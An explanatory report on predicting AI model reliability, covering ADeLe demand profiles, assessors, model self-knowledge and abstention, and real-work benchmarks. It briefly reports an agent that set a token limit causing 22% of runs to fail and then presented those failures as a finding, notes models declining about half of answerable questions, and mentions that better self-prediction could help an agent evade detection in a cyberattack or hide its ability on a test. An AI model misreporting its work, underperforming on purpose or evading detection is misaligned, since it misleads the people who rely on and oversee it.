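GPT-4o applies the rubrics to each question, and the full set of scores is the question's demand profile. Its scores for a medical question about a 58-year-old man included 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o score 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which took almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and settled on consensus scores. GPT-4o's agreement with those scores averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

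### An ability score marks a coin flip

To measure a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the instances and plot its success rate at each level of each scale. A model might fail the medical question because of the knowledge it needs, which would unfairly lower the model's score for quantitative reasoning. The curve for a scale therefore uses only instances on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

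P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (d − a)))

where d is the demand level, s is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the probability is 50%. The abilities on all 18 scales make up the model's ability profile.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 instances on which its average accuracy was 62%. Adding thousands of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but it would not change the success rate at each difficulty level or the ability score. This makes an ability score easier to carry over to a new test than a benchmark average.

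However, an ability of 4.3 means that the model fails half the time at level 4.3. The level at which it is reliable is lower, and how much lower depends on the steepness of the curve. For an ability of 4.3:

| Steepness (s) | 90% success | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 2.1 | level 1.4 | no level |
| 2 | level 3.2 | level 2.8 | level 2.0 |
| 3 | level 3.6 | level 3.3 | level 2.8 |

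Two models with the same ability score can therefore differ a lot in how much work someone can safely give them, and an ability profile alone doesn't show this. Some of the published curves are also well below 100% at level 0, so a model with such a curve may not be 95% reliable at any level.

Scores above 5 need even more caution, because the rubrics don't separate levels beyond 5. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that assumption half the total weight in the fit. An ability score of 7 mostly means that the model still did well on the hardest questions available.

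The profiles are more informative about differences between models. Larger models had more knowledge. Models that write out their reasoning were better at logic, working with quantities, finding relevant information, and working out what people believe, although only about 300 instances tested that last ability. The largest model in a family scored only slightly higher than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

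### One weak ability

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model whose levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it has only level 2 of the second, and the task needs level 4. They can therefore predict that the model will fail because of this gap, and also predict what would help, such as a version of the task that needs less of the second ability.

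With a steepness of 1, the chances of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the task needs all four, the model can't succeed more than 12% of the time, however good its other abilities are.

Zhou and colleagues tried to turn a whole profile into one prediction with a formula that averages such probabilities, along with unguessability. Without unguessability, the ordinary average in this example is 67% and the geometric mean is 52%. Neither predicts the failure the example is meant to illustrate, because the three strong abilities offset the weak one. Across all instances, the best version of the formula ranked successes above failures fairly well, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

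Their main method therefore learns how the demands combine. It trains a separate assessor for each model to predict whether the model will succeed on an instance before the model is run on it. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It receives the 19 values for each instance and learns from a record of which instances the model got right. Training each assessor takes about four seconds once the ratings exist.

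### The test on 15 models

Zhou and colleagues tested assessors for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose overall accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%. They measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. They compared the demand ratings with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One averages GloVe word vectors, an older way of representing words as numbers. The other is a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs in the 2025 preprint, with more weight on the more accurate models:

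| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The published results are almost the same as the preprint's. The ADeLe Team's summary of the *Nature* paper gives a figure for each model on familiar and held-out tasks, and none differs from the preprint's by more than 0.006.

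Rating a task's demands predicted success no better than fine-tuning a language model on the questions when the tasks were familiar, but it did better on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most to someone with a new task. Predictions from word vectors were worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o, probably because the words that went with success in one benchmark went with failure in another. Word vectors are a weak basis for comparison, though, because GPT-4o's demand ratings can reflect much more about a question. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison, and it did only modestly worse on unfamiliar tasks.

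An AUROC of 0.75 still means that when the assessor compares a success with a failure, it ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The AUROC also dropped more for some models than for others between familiar tasks and held-out benchmarks. It fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. The leading models of 2026 are more like o1 than GPT-4o, so the average AUROC may overstate how well their successes can be predicted.

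The assessors' probabilities were well calibrated, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 on held-out benchmarks. An error of 4 points is small enough to distinguish a task with 60% success from one with 90%, but too large to distinguish 95% from 99%.

Much of this predictive power comes from simple features. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability (how unusual, long and hard to guess a question is) had an average AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. On held-out benchmarks, these three values gave only 0.64, while the other 16 gave 0.73, so the ratings of ability and knowledge add most when the task is new. Six of the 19 values gave 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on held-out benchmarks, so an assessor that uses fewer values might work nearly as well.

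The project's site, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, shows profiles only for the 15 models, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have come out since. A study of workplace tasks has profiled six other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on different scales. None of these 21 models belongs to the generation of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

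### Item response theory

Psychologists were comparing ability with difficulty long before anyone tested language models. Item response theory estimates both from a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

This is the ADeLe curve with a steepness of 1 and a single difficulty for each question instead of 18 demands. Questions that most test-takers get wrong receive a high difficulty, and test-takers who answer them correctly receive a high ability. More complex versions also estimate how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers and how often a guess succeeds.

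Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from how models perform on it, so nobody has to decide what makes a question hard. If models struggle with tables that continue over a page break, those questions will receive a high difficulty even if no rubric mentions page breaks. This is an advantage over ADeLe for comparing models on an existing test. Researchers also use item response theory to pick a small set of questions that gives nearly the same result as a whole benchmark.

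But a question has no difficulty score until several test-takers have tried it, so the method can't predict success on a contract that no model has read. One extension, the linear logistic test model, avoids this problem by calculating difficulty from a list of what each question requires. It still gives each test-taker only one overall ability score, which can't show that a model knows medicine well but plans badly.

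The ADeLe Team also objects that the scale depends on which models are in the table. If nearly every model in a generation has an ability, that ability doesn't explain the differences between them, and a statistical search for underlying abilities won't find it. Such searches in language models have found one, two or three abilities. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results, so a new release doesn't change the scores of older models.

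The team similarly argues that popular single-number measures are useful for following progress but less useful for choosing between two models for a particular job. One such measure, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to put models on one scale. Another, from the independent evaluator METR, is how long a task a model can complete, which is close to ADeLe's volume scale.

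ADeLe's scores still depend on the rubrics and on the model that applies them. If GPT-4o rates the demands of legal questions too low, every model's profile will contain the error.

### Which instances to turn away

The company could use these predictions by having an assessor check each contract first and send a lawyer the ones it predicts the model will get wrong. PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures how well this works by scoring a model and its assessor as a pair. The assessor sees the input but not the model's answer, though it may use the model's internal activity as the model processes the input.

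The assessor can reject instances in order of predicted chance of success, starting with the lowest. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining instances against the share rejected. It starts at the model's accuracy on all instances and, if the assessor predicts well, rises as more are rejected. A user chooses an error limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%, and reads off the largest share of instances the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them within that limit. This share is the size of the operating region.

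A less accurate model can have the larger region. Suppose the company tries two models on 100 contracts each, and the assessors sort the contracts by confidence:

| Assessor's confidence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 right out of 20 | 58 right out of 60 |
| Medium | 33 right out of 40 | 10 right out of 20 |
| Low | 28 right out of 40 | 2 right out of 20 |
| All contracts | 80 right out of 100 | 70 right out of 100 |

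With an error limit of 5%, the company can give Model A only the 20 high-confidence contracts, of which the model gets one wrong. It can give Model B 60, of which the model gets two wrong. A limit of 10% allows no more contracts, because adding the medium-confidence group would raise the error rate to 13% for Model A and 15% for Model B. At 20%, the company can give Model A all the contracts, but Model B only 80.

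| Error limit | Region for Model A | Region for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% |

Which model is better depends on how many mistakes the company can tolerate. These regions are also only estimates, because two errors in 60 contracts could occur even if the true error rate were about 10%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the method on 41 models, each with 12 assessors that worked from the text of the question. They trained and tested the assessors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most assessors did little better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. With a limit of 20%, some of the stronger models had a fairly large operating region, as expected, since the best model was already right 75% of the time. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and 5%, and at stricter limits they were close to zero for every pair of model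 and assessor.

The regions were even smaller when the researchers applied the assessors to a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, without retraining them. The best pairs also differed between the two benchmarks. Even within MMLU-Pro, the ranking changed with the error limit, so a company should compare models at the limit it plans to use.

In the most successful pair at the 20% limit, the assessor for GPT-4o was most confident about short questions that looked simple, including some that GPT-4o got wrong. It was least confident about very long questions, many of them on law or engineering, including some that GPT-4o got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these mistakes to GPT-4o failing on unexpected questions, but an assessor that mostly treats length as difficulty could also make them.

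### Telling tasks apart is easier than telling contracts apart

ADeLe's results look much better than these. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the assessor for o1 predicted at least a 90% chance of success on 8,926 of the 16,108 instances. The assessor was nearly perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks, so o1's operating region at a 10% error limit would cover at least 55% of the instances.

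The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because ADeLe's instances come from 63 very different tasks. Suppose half of the instances come from a task on which a model is right 95% of the time, and half from one on which it is right 20% of the time. An assessor that identifies the task but gives every instance of it the same score would get an AUROC of 0.88, yet it wouldn't help someone who had already chosen the task to predict which instances the model will get right.

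An AUROC of 0.84 over a mixture of tasks is therefore good evidence that demand ratings can help choose which tasks to give a model, but much weaker evidence that they can pick out the contracts the model will get wrong. To test whether they can, the company would have to measure the AUROC within its own task, using its own contracts.

### Matching models to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work is worth trying with AI. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), they followed ADeLe's approach but wrote rubrics for 18 other abilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people, which they chose because most jobs need them.

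GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated how much of 18 abilities each of almost 20,000 benchmark questions needed. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings of them agreed so little. For many of the remaining 16, a question that needed a lot of one usually needed a lot of another, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. They then estimated these eight abilities for six models from Google and OpenAI.

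The six profiles were similar. The models were strongest at recalling facts, using language and understanding people, and weakest at planning actions and reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning on a logarithmic scale, while the next best model scored 2.37. No question had a combined demand at level 5, and few reached level 4, so the highest ability estimates, around 6, are rough.

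To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to do things ranked highest for almost every activity.

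With this approach, people answer questions about their own work, which they know well, instead of guessing what a model can do. Their answers stay useful when a new model comes out, since only the model's profile needs updating. But the points show only how much each ability matters compared with the others, not what level of each the work needs, so checking invoices and auditing a bank might get the same points.

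The suitability score is a weighted geometric mean of a model's abilities, which ranks models in the same order as a weighted average of their log abilities. If a job depends equally on language and planning, a model with log abilities of 6 in language and 1 in planning gets the same score as one with 4 and 3, because both average 3.5. But if the job requires good planning, the first model will probably do badly. The formula can penalise weak abilities more heavily, but someone has to decide how much.

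Prunty and colleagues describe the score as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a probability of success, and their tests don't support a stronger claim. They simulated 20 artificial models with known abilities and recovered the suitability rankings with a correlation of 0.91. But the simulation made the same assumptions as the method about how abilities combine, and they leave it to later work to test whether those assumptions hold for real tasks.

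### Do human categories fit a model?

ADeLe's scales draw on research into human and animal minds, and its designers wanted people to understand them. A model may fail for reasons that these categories leave out. The 19 values don't cover a document's language or a scan's quality, so they could easily miss a weakness in Finnish invoices. Any two instances with the same values also get the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two wordings of a question usually get the same ratings even when a model answers them differently. The same would probably be true of many sets of prompts in Humanity's First Exam, where models often failed one version and solved the other three.

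The levels may not match human difficulty very well either. In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests passing may require level 4 of the scale for understanding other minds. Read literally, the scale implies that only about three people in 10,000 could reach that level, but most children pass the test by about age five.

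One defence of the scales is that they only have to predict success. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe's scales with two other sets of categories, using the formula that needs no training. The average AUROC was 0.76 with ADeLe's scales, 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, and 0.67 with a list of the ways people use generative models. ADeLe's categories therefore carry useful information, but they aren't necessarily the right ones. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters fairly little if researchers then test which scales predict success. The most useful scales also differed between model families.

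GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its success was the easiest to predict, but probably not because it had supplied the ratings. It was also the most predictable model for the two text-based methods, which didn't use those ratings.

Limited coverage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use current models as agents. ADeLe's instances are all text, and few of them require a model to take a series of actions. The scales leave out navigation, and nobody has yet extended them to pictures or robots. An agent's task is also hard to rate in advance, because a rating of the request alone can't account for problems that arise during the task. A request to move a flight to Friday looks easy but may become difficult if the booking system returns an error or the fare rules conflict.

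The instances are also becoming too easy. An assessor learns from a model's failures, and a model that got 99% of the 16,108 instances right would provide only about 160 failures. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions, and Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, also describes the hope of extending the method from what models can do to what they tend to do, which would matter for safety.

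The company with the contracts could use ratings like these to decide whether to try date extraction, but a few features of its own may work better for choosing individual contracts. It could record whether the end date is written out or depends on another event, and whether the page is a scan, then check which features go with mistakes. In the earlier example, the model got 2% of 950 plain contracts and 20% of 50 awkward ones wrong. Sending the 50 awkward ones to a lawyer would cut the model's mistakes from 29 to 19. The remaining mistakes would be in plain contracts, which probably all have much the same demand profile.

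## Do models know which tasks they can do?

An outside assessor may not be able to tell which of the company's plain contracts the model will get wrong, but the model's own confidence might predict it. If the model declined every contract it was going to get wrong, the contracts it accepted would make up its operating region.

A model "knows" what it can do if its stated confidence or its refusals predict its success. Such a model would be much easier to test. If it declined the tasks it would fail, the company could treat everything it accepted as one group and check 300 contracts instead of 3,000.

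### Before the attempt and after it

A model can state its confidence before it attempts a task or after it answers. For the contracts, confidence in a finished answer is enough, because the company loses little if the model extracts a date and then flags it as doubtful. An agent that changes airline bookings needs a confidence estimate before it acts, since a failed attempt could leave a customer without a seat.

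In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of confidence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. To measure confidence in finished answers, they showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". The largest model's answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

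For confidence in advance, they added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions that the model had already tried 30 times each. It learned to predict the share of correct attempts from the question alone. These are its AUROCs on new questions, along with those of a version trained on the first four kinds of question in the table:

| Kind of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
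|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions were often much worse on types of questions missing from the training data, where users need them most. But they changed sensibly with context. For example, the predicted chance of knowing which state opened a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

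It is unclear how much of this is self-knowledge, because the extra output may have learned only which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so an outside assessor could learn most of what the extra output learned.

### Right on average, wrong about which

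Suppose three models each get 80 out of 100 contracts right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. The third gets the same contracts right as the second but gives 99% confidence to the group of 80 and 70% to the group of 20.

| | Average confidence | AUROC | Mistakes left after a lawyer takes the 20 least confident |
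|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 0.5 | about 16 |
| Second model | 80% | 0.875 | 4 |
| Third model | 93% | 0.875 | 4 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing contracts, so the lawyer may as well take 20 at random. The third model is overconfident but much more useful. The company can check some of its answers and learn that "70%" really means 20%, but this kind of correction can't help the first model.

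Something close to the first case has happened in practice. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had small models decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They fine-tuned one model on correct decisions, with explanations written by a stronger model. It then chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right, even though the near match between those two rates suggests excellent self-knowledge. It would have done slightly better by attempting every problem.

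Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct decision, raised this to 87.8%. It also preserved the models' mathematical ability, which fine-tuning on the decisions alone reduced by about two thirds on average. However, a model counted as able to solve a mathematics problem if one of five attempts succeeded, so it was learning to predict its capability rather than its reliability.

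### Nine offers at a dollar each

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated in advance their probability of solving each task, and separately wrote the programs. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but more capable models tended to do this better only in the Claude family. The researchers had to turn off the models' reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

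In a second experiment, a model received nine offers of programming work in a row. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. The results stayed in its prompt. Since the model could do half of the tasks, accepting every offer or none would earn zero on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer.

Experience of failure helped some models. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious and turned down the offers it was less confident about, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, although they had failed half of the tasks. Their decisions mostly matched their stated probabilities, so the bad choices came from estimates that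 were too high.

These results give little evidence about whether a model knows its individual weaknesses. For most of the models, the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for models in general. It is harder for a model to recognise the contracts that it alone gets wrong.

In the third experiment, the models worked on 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 actions each, and estimated their chance of success again after every action. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than after the first action, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned at length did no better than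 the others.

The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but some later models have also been overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before they started command-line tasks, and every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time.

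Training can improve an agent's early estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training raised the AUROC of these estimates at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The trained agent was better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to succeed, but when it tried the same task several times, its confidence at the first step still didn't predict which attempts would succeed.

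Better self-prediction would also carry risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid the actions most likely to fail and expose it. A model hiding its ability could aim more accurately for a particular test score.

### Asking about effort

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to learn which tasks it can do. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, the effort the task took, its ability and its understanding from 1 to 10. It also gave three ratings related to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was, but these were of little use.

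Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. On average, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing a rating in advance would give a smaller gain, because the best one differed between models.

The most useful rating also depended on the task. Effort worked best for most tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence were more often best for recalling facts. This makes sense because a model can produce a wrong date of birth with as little effort as a right one, while a longer calculation has more steps that can go wrong. Mistakes on factual tasks were easier to predict overall.

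Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and reported effort still predicted mistakes after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. The effort ratings therefore seem to reflect something about the particular model, though this doesn't show that the model is observing its own workings.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether these ratings help before an answer exists. They let models decline difficult questions, in some cases after considering their confidence, effort or ability. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that four of the models got right:

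| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |

Considering effort helped Claude a lot, but even in the best case it was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. Gemini's ratings helped predict which questions it would miss, but it rarely declined those questions.

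### Why guessing pays

Models may answer too often partly because of how developers train and score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to next-word prediction. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. They prove that, in an idealised setting, a model trained only to predict text will get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once.

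Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats declining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. According to *KARL* (2026), training two small models with rewards only for right answers eliminated their refusals.

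The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer costs L points and a refusal costs nothing, an answer with probability p of being right is worth

p − L × (1 − p)

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L), so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if L is 1, 75% if L is 3, and 90% if L is 9. The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models, as Kalai and colleagues' results for two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions show:

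| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than the zero a model would get by never answering.

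An external check worked better than relying on the model to hold back answers. The researchers generated two answers to each question and withheld them if they disagreed. Even with no stated penalty for wrong answers, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Judged by accuracy alone, this is a decline. The check can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, like most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on Humanity's First Exam.

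Developers can also reward a model during training for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward can substantially reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### How much of the boundary can a model draw?

Some current models rarely give a wrong answer when they don't know the answer to a short factual question. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures how often models do this, and that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The rate is as low as 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. A different model, Claude Fable 5.2, is the most accurate, with 79% of answers right.

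LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate of wrong guesses, at 8%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model also answers most of the questions it could get right. Some models decline too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions.

A model can also refuse often without adjusting to how heavily mistakes are penalized. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the kind of stated scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, the refusal rate barely changed when the required probability of being right rose from 50% to 90%. Larger models may do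 better, as the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did.

Moon got more control by applying the threshold outside the model. He used checked answers to work out how often the model was right at each level of stated probability, then accepted only answers whose estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But when he used checked answers from one trivia collection to set the threshold for another, the results at 75% were worse than never answering. A company therefore can't rely on someone else's figures for how often a model is right when it says it is "90% confident" about the company's own contracts.

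For the company, self-reports are probably good enough to decide which contracts a lawyer should read first. Suppose the model gets 29 dates wrong in 1,000 contracts, and 15 of those mistakes are in the 100 contracts it is least confident about. Sending those 100 to the lawyer cuts the error rate on the rest from 2.9% to about 1.6%. The rest still contain 14 wrong dates, and the company can discover that errors remain only by having someone check a sample of those contracts too.

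The check also has to be repeated when the prompt changes. Moon trained one model to decline a question unless its chance of being right met a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when he added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

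## When is the evidence good enough to rely on a model for real work?

How reliable a model has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a correct set of dates for a contract is worth 10 to the company, and a mistake that nobody notices costs 200, perhaps because the contract renews itself for another year. If the model gets a share p of the contracts right, using its answers unchecked is worth

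10p − 200(1 − p) = 210p − 200

per contract on average. This is above zero only if p is higher than about 95%. With a less reliable model, the company would do better to let its lawyers find the dates.

The company could also pay someone to check every answer. Suppose a check costs 3 and catches every mistake, and a caught mistake costs nothing extra because a lawyer then handles the contract as before. Using the model with checks is worth 10p − 3 per contract, which is above zero if the model is right more than 30% of the time. The check saves 200 × (1 − p) on average, so it is worth paying for until the model is 98.5% reliable. The 95% threshold does not apply to a company that can check. At 96% reliability, the company gains 1.6 per contract without checking and 6.6 with it.

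The same costs determine how much testing the company needs. If the model handles 200 contracts without a mistake, the rule of three puts its error rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is low enough to drop the check. If an unnoticed mistake cost 2,000, the company would need 2,000 error-free contracts. A small business that can't get that many has to keep checking.

It makes sense to apply the thresholds to each kind of contract separately. If the model gets 1% of 950 plain contracts and 20% of 50 awkward ones wrong, its overall error rate is nearly 2%, and a company going by that figure would check every contract. But the model's 99% accuracy on plain contracts is above the 98.5% threshold, so they form an operating region where the company can skip the check, and it only needs to check the awkward ones.

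### Tests on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model worked without human help and got its own workspace, one attempt at each task and about as much context as a new employee would get. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its staff.

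The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

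*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November, again with six models graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of ability. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

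In the cost calculation, p is the share of results that are good enough to use. By Epoch's standard for employees, that share was zero, so the 82% score should not be used as p. The result somewhat understates the model's reliability, though, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task for which Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

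OpenAI uses a looser definition of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. The estimates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) count a task as a success if the agent completed it without human help:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
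| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates and are hard to compare with Epoch's scores. An agent can finish without help and still leave an unnoticed mistake. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rates apply to those tasks, not to research in general. Still, the gap between 79% and 25% is far too large for one overall figure to describe both types of work.

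The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as animating an advertisement or redesigning an engagement ring. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on a project, by their own account, and that clients paid about $600. Human judges (three in the original study) compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if they think a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good.

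The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% in November. Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But a Claude model that already had more time and better software scored only about 4%, so most of the improvement probably comes from better models.

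A success rate of 41.3% is too low for unchecked work, but it may be high enough for a client who inspects everything. If a rejected project costs nothing beyond the inspection, the client gains as long as inspecting a project costs less than 41.3% of what an acceptable one is worth. In October 2025 that limit would have been 2.5%. The projects are also tidier than most office work because, as Brand and Burnham note, the agent receives everything it needs at the start and never has to ask the client what they meant.

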